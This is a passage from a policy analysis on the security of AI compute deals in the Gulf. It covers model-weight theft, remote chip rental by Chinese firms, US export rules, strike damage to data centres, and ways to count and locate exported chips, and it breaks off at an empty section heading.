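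The UAE already uses similar technology to keep its own secrets from the US government. G42 told CSIS that software from its subsidiary Core42, running on Microsoft's confidential computing, encrypts data so that a foreign government that obtained it under a law such as the Cloud Act could not read it. One rack could therefore hold both an American company's model weights and Emirati state data, with each side trying to hide its part from the other. This seems workable, but it limits what the American operator can see of its tenants' work.

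### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are much larger than the text a model produces, so an operator can slow their theft, while still letting the text out, by limiting how fast data leaves the enclave. Copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about nine days at 10 megabits per second. Thiergart and colleagues want this limit to be physical, so that it still works if the software protections fail.

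The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely hamper legitimate use.

Both views may be right for different sites. A research enclave with a few dozen users can manage on a slow connection. A site that sends its customers a million words a second needs about 6 megabytes per second, which is enough to copy the whole model out in two days. The cap would still give security staff time to notice a theft, but they would also need to check what data was leaving.

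### Keeping the best weights elsewhere

The only complete protection is not to store the weights at the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends confining a model's weights to a small number of physical locations. The recommendation is meant to help governments monitor how AI systems are used, but it would also leave thieves with fewer targets. Customers in the Gulf could still use a model hosted in another country.

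The main drawback is for customers whose data has to stay in the UAE. Emirati law generally requires companies to store and process health data locally. M42, a G42 healthcare company that had collected about 700,000 DNA samples by late 2024, would need government permission to analyse them with a model in Texas.

A deal could instead ban only the newest models. One G42 executive told CSIS that it would be reasonable for the United States to keep the latest chips to itself for a period such as six months before exporting them. A developer could delay sending weights by the same period, so anyone who stole them in Abu Dhabi would get a model that was already six months old. This seems like a good compromise, as long as the contract's definition of "newest" does not depend on what the developer calls its models.

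### What CSIS saw on its tour

The CSIS researchers toured a 21 MW data centre in the UAE in October 2024, which G42 and its developer Khazna had built for Microsoft. Representatives of both companies told them that its security matched typical American commercial standards. The researchers found no evidence against this, and the site looked consistent with normal industry practice.

G42's documents listed the measures required by its export licences, stricter checks on customers who train frontier models, and more than 100 controls from a catalogue published by NIST, the US standards agency. G42 had adopted those controls voluntarily, so the number does not show whether the company left out the difficult ones. CSIS considered many of the measures standard for commercial data centres and said their effectiveness depended on technical details it did not have.

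The visit is useful evidence that the site had real security, but it can't show that the site could resist a state attacker. Visitors on a guided tour can see guards, fences and locked doors, but not who still has an old password or how the guards behave at night. The tour also covered only one building, and Khazna reportedly had 24 data centres in the country at the time.

The UAE government paid for some of the visitors' travel and accommodation, and its embassy suggested some of the meetings. CSIS disclosed this, and RAND paid for its own participants. The UAE had no input into the published findings, which are cautious. Still, a supplier should send inspectors at its own expense and let them choose which building to inspect.

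Audits would be better evidence than a tour. CSIS cites a press report that US Defense Department contractors check the Microsoft-operated sites for weaknesses China could exploit, but gives no results. A G42 executive complained that compliance costs were driving customers to competitors with looser controls. This suggests that the controls had some practical effect and that G42 has a commercial reason to relax them.

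### How far commercial security reaches

RAND's five security levels offer a way to judge these measures. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to define each level by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Guarded data centres, visitor logs, encrypted transfers |
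| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, supervised access for everyone |

Estimates of AI companies' security range from SL2 to SL3. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that no company met SL3. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* finds it credible that Google DeepMind had reached SL2 and guesses that OpenAI was slightly above it. The more recent *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3.

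These are outsiders' judgements, and they concern the developers rather than data centres in the Gulf. On this evidence, good commercial practice reaches SL2 and the best companies may have reached SL3. That should be enough against most criminals, but defending against China would require SL4 for its routine operations and SL5 if it made a particular model a priority.

More spending would not quickly close the gap. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that nobody could use standard products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Thiergart and colleagues are aiming for SL5 in 2028 or 2029, and their design covers models that a company trains and uses internally on an isolated network. A Gulf site that sells AI services to the public has to connect to outside networks, so it could not follow that design as written.

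The levels also mostly assume that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly. RAND warns that security will be significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations on their own soil. The UAE has such a history. CSIS cites reporting on years of covert hacking and surveillance by the government and the Emirati firm DarkMatter. G42 reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter after a scandal in 2019. An SL3 building in Abu Dhabi therefore gives less protection against the Emirati government than the same building would in Ohio.

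### The models in the Gulf now

Microsoft has publicly gone furthest in putting AI models in the UAE, where its chips already run models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CSIS, G42 and Khazna were building three more data centres for Microsoft in late 2024, with a combined 160 MW, enough for 80,000 to 90,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. OpenAI is also due to operate systems at Stargate UAE, which would put its models at the site if it serves customers from there.

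The companies' published commitments on weight security are mostly general. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and G42, and lists weight security as a common element. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that Google DeepMind's policy refers to RAND's security levels without specifying the measures needed to reach them, because the company expects those measures to evolve substantially. An outsider could not learn from such a policy what protects a particular copy of the weights in Abu Dhabi.

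Just Security argues that the July 2026 rule may make weights harder to protect from cyber theft, because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. The concern is fair, but G42 can host a closed model only if the developer agrees. OpenAI or Anthropic could refuse to send weights to any site until an independent team had tried and failed to copy them. A developer would learn more from such a test than from a list of controls, and RAND already recommends such tests at SL4.

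### War damage and custody of the hardware

All these protections depend on the building being intact and guarded. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE directly, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre research group, called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

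Cloud companies protect against local accidents by dividing a region into "availability zones", separate data centres that back one another up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the attack disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once, so the standard recovery plans failed. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March, and eWeek's *Iran Conflict Escalation Disrupts Amazon’s Middle East Cloud Operations* (2026) reports that Amazon urged customers to keep moving their work elsewhere. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's Bahrain sites again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed.

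In September, Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain, where the damage had exceeded what its services were designed to withstand (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026). Most customers had been able to resume work in other regions using backups or data they could still reach (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Amazon is replacing the damaged infrastructure but has not said when services will return.

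Amazon opened these regions in 2019 and 2022, before the large AI deals. But the Revolutionary Guards have also threatened the Stargate UAE campus in a video, so anyone designing a compute deal should plan for a strike on an AI cluster.

Such a strike could cause a leak as well as an outage. Alarms and cameras may lose power while firefighters, soldiers and salvage crews walk through rooms that normally admit a handful of people. If the American operator evacuated its staff, G42's guards might be the only people left on site. A partner could also report five racks as burnt when someone had in fact removed them. News reports on the Amazon strikes do not mention missing hardware, but a deal should settle the following points before there is any damage:

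- Authority: The American operator should be able to shut down the cluster and cancel its keys from abroad without asking the owner or the host.
- Evacuation: Nobody can move 660 tonnes of racks under fire, so the plan should cover people and data. The operator deletes the local weights and keeps the master copy outside the region. The host agrees in advance which customer data may leave the country in an emergency.
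- Damaged hardware: Staff from both companies record every recovered machine and destroy its disks on site. Any chip whose remains they cannot find counts as missing, and the supplier delivers replacements only for the chips they have accounted for.
- Custody: The owner logs who guarded the site and when. If there is a gap, the operator treats the surviving machines as compromised until inspectors have examined them, then issues new keys.
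- Relocation: The parties name a fallback site and obtain any export permission it needs, so that surviving chips don't end up in an unapproved warehouse.

The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. These would protect the machines better against drones but would probably have fewer entrances, so an operator should secure its own right of entry before it agrees to put chips or weights in a bunker that the host's forces guard.

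## Controlling who can rent the computing power from abroad

Guards and locked doors don't control who rents computing power from a data center, because customers can use the chips remotely. A company in Shenzhen could rent a few hundred chips in Abu Dhabi, train a model on them, download the weights and close its account. An inspector who counted the chips the next day would not detect this, because none would be missing.

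Limits on outgoing data would not help much either, because a tenant is entitled to download its own work. The operator therefore has to control who gets an account and what they do with it.

### What 1% of the cluster can train

Suppose a Chinese company rents 350 GB300s, 1% of the example cluster, for 90 days. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that the tenant gets 40% of the theoretical maximum:

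350 chips × 7.8 million seconds × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations

In 90 days, the tenant would get about four-fifths of the computing power used to train DeepSeek-V3, and in 109 days it would get all of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released that model in December 2024, when it was one of the strongest with published weights. DeepSeek's technical report lists 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Meta put the training of its largest Llama 3.1 model, also from 2024, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 14 times what the tenant would get in 90 days.

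The total would range from 2.0 × 10²⁴ at 30% utilisation to 3.4 × 10²⁴ at 50%. A tenant that did most of the work in an 8-bit format, as DeepSeek did, might nearly double it. But the DeepSeek figure covers only the final run, and a company also needs computing power for the experiments before it.

One percent of the cluster could train a very capable model, though not one that would rival the best American models of 2026. An operator could let this happen and still truthfully report that 99% of its capacity went to approved customers.

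### Why renting is not exporting

The Export Control Reform Act lets the US government control exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, but a chip rented remotely does not move. BIS had also treated cloud computing as outside its controls since 2009. The law firm Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) describes how data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East have used this gap to build businesses renting chips to customers in countries that could not buy them.

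There are exceptions. If a customer obtains controlled technology over the connection, that can count as an export to the customer's country. Americans who support certain activities abroad may also need a licence from BIS or the Treasury, so an American operator has more reason to be careful than a local one does.

BIS could also forbid particular tenants through chip export licence conditions. Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that the agency has not historically used this power. That seems too sweeping, because Microsoft's 2024 licence for the UAE reportedly barred the company from training models for people from countries under a US arms embargo. The claim fits Southeast Asia better. Nvidia generally needed no licence to sell to an Indonesian-owned data centre in Indonesia, so BIS had nothing to attach conditions to. The July 2026 rule put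 G42 in a similar position.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 closed much of this gap. However, Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, notes that it is an interim final rule, which lets an agency act first and consider comments afterwards, so BIS may still revise it.

The threshold of about 200 GB300s is worth revising because it measures the chips' capacity and not how long a tenant uses them. On the assumptions above, a tenant that rented 199 for a year would get about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for almost two DeepSeek-V3 runs.

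### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been working on a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act (RASA), which would let BIS regulate remote use of a controlled item as well as its shipment. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version the month before, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), a statement from McCormick's office. The House bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. At the end of July, Freshfields described the Senate measure as still awaiting a vote.

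RASA could become law as part of the annual defence bill, but it does not seem to be among the measures Congress has chosen to add. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, approved adding three chip-export bills on December 3. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The other two appeared to be the Chip Security Act and the Match Act when *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) covered the plan in July.

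Passing RASA would not ban any rental by itself, because BIS would still have to write the rules. How much it could regulate depends on which version passes:

| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Who is renting | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including Hong Kong and Macau |
| What they use | Any item subject to American export rules | Only items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips |
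| Type of service | Any network connection, apparently including finished software | Only rental of the basic computing infrastructure |

IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, calls the Senate's definition of the service too narrow. That definition would cover a Chinese company that rented bare machines from G42 and installed its own training software. But if G42 ran the software and the customer supplied only data and settings, the service might count as a "platform" and fall outside the law. IAPS recommends adding platforms to the definition, which seems right because the customer gets a trained model either way.

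RASA would also cover data centres in the United States, where BIS has little power over rentals because a domestic chip sale is not an export. Without that coverage, a Chinese company that was refused computing power in Abu Dhabi could try to rent it in Virginia.

Tan gives several arguments against restricting Chinese access to cloud computing. Washington may prefer to save the restriction as a threat, China could retaliate by withholding rare earths, and operators in other countries might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork. Chinese tenants may also be a source of intelligence, because US surveillance law lets the government collect information on foreigners from American cloud providers. This last argument is weaker for the Gulf deals if G42 or Humain runs the cloud, because American agencies could not simply order either company to show them what a tenant was doing.

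### Where the parent company has its headquarters

Until November, the main American rule on Chinese companies outside China was the 2023 licence requirement for sending them chips. The AI Diffusion Rule absorbed that requirement in January 2025. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, exporters were unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS said in guidance on May 31, 2026 that it did.

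The requirement depends on where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered, so it covers a Singapore company that a Shanghai group owns outright. It probably does not cover a Singapore company with Chinese founders and a 30% Chinese shareholder, though BIS did not define "ultimate parent" in the guidance.

A Chinese company's overseas office can face stricter treatment than its headquarters. Under the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, BIS reviews applications to send Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions. If the same company wants H200s for its Dubai office, BIS applies a presumption of denial.

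Many chips may have reached such offices before the guidance came out. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* suggests that shipments to places like Malaysia may have gone on for almost a year. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* cites a source who told the South China Morning Post that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands. The figure is one person's guess, and the article refers to chips in its headline but servers in its text.

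BIS said that "bona fide" data-centre operators could continue to use and service their hardware until further notice. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* interprets this as covering chips that arrived without a valid licence. This is a warning for anyone designing a deal, because a government may find it easier to tolerate installed chips than to get them back.

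The guidance does not cover rentals, so until November a Chinese company's Dubai branch could still rent a rack that it needed a licence to buy.

### Chinese companies in Southeast Asian data centres

The clearest cases of remote use are in Southeast Asia, along with a large one in Japan. Tan describes the rentals below as legal under American law as of May 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power smugglers have moved to China, describes the two suspected diversions.

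| Who | Where | What happened, according to reports | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Indonesia | Used about 2,300 Blackwell chips remotely for financial and scientific AI | Lawful |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Southeast Asia | Trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips there | Lawful |
| Tencent | Japan | Agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips | Lawful |
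| Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese AI firms | Malaysia and elsewhere | Bought advanced chips before the May 2026 guidance | Disputed: some press reports call it legal, but BIS says the licence requirement never lapsed |
| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company | Malaysia | May have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it imported | Unproven; unlawful if the chips went to China without a licence |
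| Supermicro employees | A pass-through company | Allegedly diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China | Criminal charges |

The customers in the three rentals didn't need to deceive anyone, since they could sign contracts in their own names. Tan says that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. So a supplier can't take a lack of smuggling in a country as evidence that its chips there aren't serving China.

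Tan also argues that individual rentals may be too small to matter much, since INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be enough to fine-tune a frontier model but "orders of magnitude" too few to train one. They are probably too few to train today's largest models, but 2,300 Blackwell chips running for 90 days could provide around 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, about five times as many as were used to train DeepSeek-V3. Tencent's 15,000 chips could provide roughly 10²⁶ in the same time, nearly three times as many as were used to train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model.

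IAPS cites reports that China could have remote access to the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase its total advanced computing power by about 60%. If a GB300 counts as three to five H100s, the 35,000-chip cluster in Abu Dhabi would equal 105,000 to 175,000 H100s. Renting all of it to Chinese customers would add between a sixth and a quarter to what they reportedly rent already. The two governments also discussed shipments of 500,000 chips a year, and a single year's shipments would equal at least twice the reported rentals.

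INF Tech's and Tencent's rentals are far above the threshold in the November rule, so similar new deals would probably need a licence.

### Checking a tenant, step by step

Suppose a little-known company in Singapore asks to rent 350 chips from G42 for 90 days. If G42 wants to keep out Chinese companies, it has to find out whether one is behind the request.

The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China is a useful starting point because BIS put its requirements for customer checks in writing. But the rule has a different aim from a Gulf deal. It covers the H200 and weaker chips and allows Chinese tenants that are neither military users nor on a restricted list, so a Gulf contract could borrow some of its terms but would have to be stricter.

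To check a customer's identity, the operator asks for registration documents, the names of the directors and the people who will use the account, and the bank account that will pay. It then compares these with the Entity List and sanctions lists. The location of the customer's internet connection is weak evidence because a virtual private network can hide it, as Tan notes. BIS requires the exporter to describe the data centre's checks and calls for "rigorous" procedures, but it sets no minimum standard. An operator could therefore honestly describe a weak procedure, and BIS would have to notice the weakness.

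**Ultimate owners.** The operator traces each customer's ownership up to the people or state bodies in control. BIS asks for a list of remote users that are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. BIS does not say how large a stake makes a shareholder a parent. A contract could set the threshold at 20%, as Congress did in the TikTok law, and require the operator to ask who is paying. At the $80,000 per chip implied by Tencent's deal, 350 chips would cost $28 million, so a Singapore company with three employees that wants to rent that many should be able to explain where the money comes from.

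**Resellers.** If the applicant is a cloud company, its customers matter more than its shareholders. Humain already faces this problem with Nebius. BIS extends some of its requirements to any tenant that rents the chips out again, which is worth copying. The contract should also require the reseller to disclose its customers' names and let the operator cut off an individual customer without closing the reseller's account.

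The applicant says what it will run, and the operator judges whether the order fits that purpose. For example, a customer-service chatbot usually has busy and quiet hours, so a request for 350 closely connected chips running day and night for three months looks much more like training.

BIS also requires a cloud provider to promise not to transfer model weights trained on the chips to users that the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. A similar promise in the Singapore company's rental contract would bar it from sending its finished model to an undisclosed parent in Hangzhou, even if nobody in China had ever logged in. This is a good clause, but it is very hard to enforce once the tenant has downloaded the weights.

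**Size thresholds.** Tan suggests an audit when a customer passes a certain amount of computing power, because full checks on someone who wants one chip for an afternoon would waste time. The contract should measure computing power in chip-hours, which account for both the number of chips and the length of the rental. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about 910,000 GB300 chip-hours. A threshold of 200,000 chip-hours in any 12 months, counted across all accounts with the same owner or payer, would trigger an audit of the Singapore company in its fourth week.

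A tenant could get around this by splitting its work between data centres owned by different companies. G42 cannot see what a tenant rents from Humain, but BIS or Nvidia could add up the tenant's rentals if both companies had to report them.

**Continued monitoring.** A tenant can change owners the day after it passes the checks. BIS asks for a list of intended remote users with the licence application, but the rule itself sets no timetable for updating the list. A contract should require new checks after a change of owner, a new source of payment or a sudden increase in use. Cloud providers are technically able to look at what customers run, but they generally say they do not, partly for privacy reasons. G42's pilot monitoring system would go further.

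**Reporting.** Operators need to report suspicious tenants to someone outside the data centre. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced a Cloud Security Act that would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*). Reporting would be voluntary, so the bill would do little about an operator that preferred to keep a profitable tenant. A compute deal can make reporting compulsory and set a deadline, such as 24 hours. The requirement should also cover rejected applicants, because a front company that fails at one data centre will probably apply to another.

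These checks should stop a Chinese company that applies in its own name and make it harder for a careless front company to pass. They are much less reliable against a well-funded front with real offices, a plausible business and no visible Chinese owner. The operator also does most of the checking, and it loses revenue whenever it turns someone away. Tan adds that, according to the Government Accountability Office, BIS already struggles to enforce its rules on hardware. A supplier should therefore have the right to see the file on any large tenant and reject that tenant.

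### Whether a tenant is an "end user"

Critics such as Just Security say the July 2026 rule removed the limits on Chinese remote use in the UAE. Combs reports that Core42's chief executive has called some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate". The legal answer depends on whether tenants are among the "end users" who must be on BIS's approved list. If they are, the critics were wrong from the start, because G42 could not use the exemption for chips meant for a Chinese tenant. If they are not, the list restricts who may receive the chips but not who may rent them.

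The Federal Register text does not mention tenants or remote access. It refers to the export regulations' general definition of an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the goods. A tenant uses the chips but does not receive them in any ordinary sense.

The January rule gives the broader reading some support, because BIS calls cloud customers "remote end users" there and so evidently sees them as end users of some kind. But BIS added the word "remote" and asked for a separate list of these customers, which suggests that "end users" alone might not have covered them.

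The broader reading would also have strange results. Only Emirati government agencies, G42, Core42 and the eight American companies could rent chips that G42 had received under the exemption. That would exclude First Abu Dhabi Bank. It would also exclude a hospital in India, although foreign customers are central to the campus's business case. The regulations also treat a change of end user within a country as a transfer, so G42 might need a licence every time it signed up an unlisted customer. BIS is unlikely to have intended this without saying so.

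A tenant therefore probably does not count as an end user under the July rule, so the critics were right about the gap it left. The November rule supports this reading, since BIS would have had less need for it in the UAE if the July list already covered tenants. The November rule now covers the 350-chip tenant, provided the company involved knows that the tenant is Chinese.

Without waiting for BIS to settle the question, a supplier can define "end user" in its own contract as anyone who uses the chips, directly or over a network, and list the categories of tenant it will accept. It could also ask BIS for an advisory opinion before shipping. A tenant that leases a whole rack and holds the keys to its enclosure would be a good case to ask about, because it comes much closer to "receiving" the chips than one that only has a login.

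### Copying a model by asking it questions

A Chinese company may not need to rent chips in the Gulf to benefit from American models. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. It needs only ordinary access to the American model, which might be running in Virginia. No contract with G42 or Humain can prevent that, even if every tenant in their data centres is genuine.

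Export law is unsettled here too. IAPS describes a letter in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. Anthropic shut off access, although it was unclear whether answering questions over the internet counted as exporting the models. The House version of RASA appears broad enough to let BIS control such access, but the Senate version does not. For now, it is mostly up to the model's developer to check its customers and look for accounts that collect answers on a large scale.

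## Keeping track of the chips and checking how they are used

Customer checks control who gets an account. A supplier also needs to know, months later, that the chips are still in the building and that only approved tenants are using them. These require separate checks, because an inspector can count chips but can't tell by looking at a rack whose program it is running.

### How chips have gone missing

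Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time Huang had acknowledged that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China. He maintained that the company had complied with export controls. Because the admission went against Nvidia's interests, it is good evidence that smuggling happens, but it does not show how much.

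Public estimates of the total are rough and getting old. Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* cites reports from 2025 that Chinese companies had obtained over $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips in three months. If each chip cost $50,000, including its share of the server, that would be about 20,000 chips, more than half the number in the example cluster.

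Criminal cases reveal more about the routes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the indictment over the alleged $2.5 billion Supermicro diversion concerns three men affiliated with the server maker, including an executive. Prosecutors have also alleged in an indictment that Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, helped divert AI technology to China (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

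None of these accounts describes anyone removing racks from a large, well-known data centre that was already running. The alleged diversions involved companies or employees standing between Nvidia and the final user. Avellar and Grunewald explain why this part of the trade is hard to police. A few big distributors sell to a scattered network of small resellers around the world, and Nvidia is generally not liable for a resale unless it knew that the chips would go somewhere forbidden. (It can't avoid that knowledge by ignoring warning signs.)

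Small resellers are only part of the explanation, though. Megaspeed was big enough to import tens of thousands of chips, and the Supermicro defendants had ties to a major manufacturer. These are also only the cases that investigators found. If a host government approved a diversion from a campus that its own forces guard, American prosecutors would be much less likely to hear about it.

This evidence suggests that chips are more likely to be smuggled on their way to Abu Dhabi than from a running cluster there. G42 may take delivery at any of its addresses in the UAE. At 100 MW per 35,000 chips, the first two buildings can run about 70,000, and any beyond that would sit in a warehouse. A contract should therefore require the chips to be counted from the time Nvidia ships them. It should also give G42 a deadline, such as 60 days, to switch on each chip or show it to an inspector.

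### Counting the chips

Every chip has a serial number, so the count starts with a list of those numbers. The list should come from Nvidia's shipping records rather than from the partner, which could leave out chips it had lost.

BIS doesn't have an up-to-date list of the chips at most sites. Avellar and Grunewald point out that licence applications and export filings show how many chips a customer has bought over time, not how many it has now. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Companies in the Data Center Validated End User programme must keep such logs and report twice a year, but the main Gulf deals don't use that programme.

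Given a good list, an inspector does not need to check all 35,000 chips. Suppose that 1% of them, or 350, are missing. The inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. The chance that all 300 are there is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%, so the inspector has a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. Smaller losses take far more work to find:

| Chips missing out of 35,000 | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
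|---|---|
| 3,500 (10%) | 29 |
| 350 (1%) | About 300 |
| 35 (0.1%) | Nearly 3,000 |
| 1 | 33,250 |

It probably isn't worth making 3,000 checks to find 35 missing chips, because on the earlier assumptions 35 GB300s would need about three years to match the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. Repeated visits also make small losses easier to catch. A monthly check of 300 chips would have a 26% chance of catching a 0.1% loss on any one visit, but a 97% chance over a year.

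The inspector has to sample chips at random from the whole site, and checking 300 random serial numbers would mean visiting more than 220 of the 486 racks. Checking every chip in four racks would cover almost as many chips with much less walking. But if all the missing chips had come from five racks that still looked normal from the outside, an inspector who checked four racks would have only about a 4% chance of choosing one of those five.

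Some chips will be missing even at sites that follow the rules, because chips fail and technicians remove them for repair. If 1% of the chips were away at any time, inspectors checking a sample of 300 would find about three missing without any theft. The operator therefore needs to log each removal and keep either the faulty part or the manufacturer's receipt for it. Without those records, inspectors would raise many false alarms and might learn to ignore real ones.

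### Making inspections harder to stage

A label with the right serial number doesn't prove that a server is genuine. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the Supermicro defendants allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Inspectors should therefore check that the equipment works. If a chip's identity can be verified electronically, they should do that during the inspection.

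Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective, but would reserve them for high-risk exports because of the cost. They rate video tours directed by an auditor as less effective, partly because video is easier to manipulate. They also propose requiring owners to return specified chips at short notice, which nobody yet does for export controls. This would interrupt a tenant's work, but the supplier could then examine the chip in its own laboratory.

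It is less clear who would do all this. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the agency's resource gap. They suggest independent auditors accredited by BIS, but no accreditation system exists yet. Nvidia says it will keep checking customers' sites after shipment, though it has an interest in not finding problems at a large customer. A Gulf contract could let the US government choose an outside auditor and require the partner to pay the fees in advance, so that the partner couldn't withhold them after an unwelcome report.

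### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification can check where chips are between inspections. Satellite positioning is impractical inside data centres, so most proposals measure how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early comparison of the options, found this approach the most promising.

To check a chip's location, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends it a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip can be at most about 100 km away. Detours and busy equipment can make a nearby chip look distant, but a distant chip can't reply faster than its signal can travel. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible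 AI Development* (2025) describes how a regulator can narrow down the area by combining delays from several landmarks.

Shenzhen is about 6,000 km from Abu Dhabi, so a chip there would need at least 60 milliseconds to respond to a landmark server in Abu Dhabi, while a chip in the right building might need two or three. Measuring response times is therefore a good way to show that a chip has not gone to China.

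Location verification based on signal delay is poor at telling one building in the UAE from another. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that it is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. G42 would need a licence to move a rack to a nearby data centre belonging to e&, but the measured delay might hardly change if it did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a landmark very close to the chip can give a much more precise result, so a supplier could ask to put one on the campus.

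The equipment would not be a big obstacle. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update, and that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. A deal covering a handful of Gulf sites would need far fewer. But a chip has to be running and connected to reply, so the method would help little during shipping and storage, when diversion seems most likely.

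The secret key is another weak point, because it is the only evidence that the responding device is the right chip. The delay shows only how far away the device is. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to the chip, as G42 has in Abu Dhabi, might be able to extract the key.

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. In their test, a chip's processing units race to reach a shared counter, and their order of arrival serves as a fingerprint. Among 24 Nvidia H200 chips, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time.

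This is promising, but the trial covered only 24 chips. Given its margin of error, the failure rate could be 1.5% even with two runs, which would mean 525 misidentified chips in the example cluster. It is also harder to tell 35,000 chips apart than 24. Nobody yet knows whether the fingerprints stay the same as chips age or their temperature changes. Because each run took about 2.9 seconds, the run time would have to be predictable to within a millisecond to locate a chip to within 100 km.

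### Nvidia's tracking software

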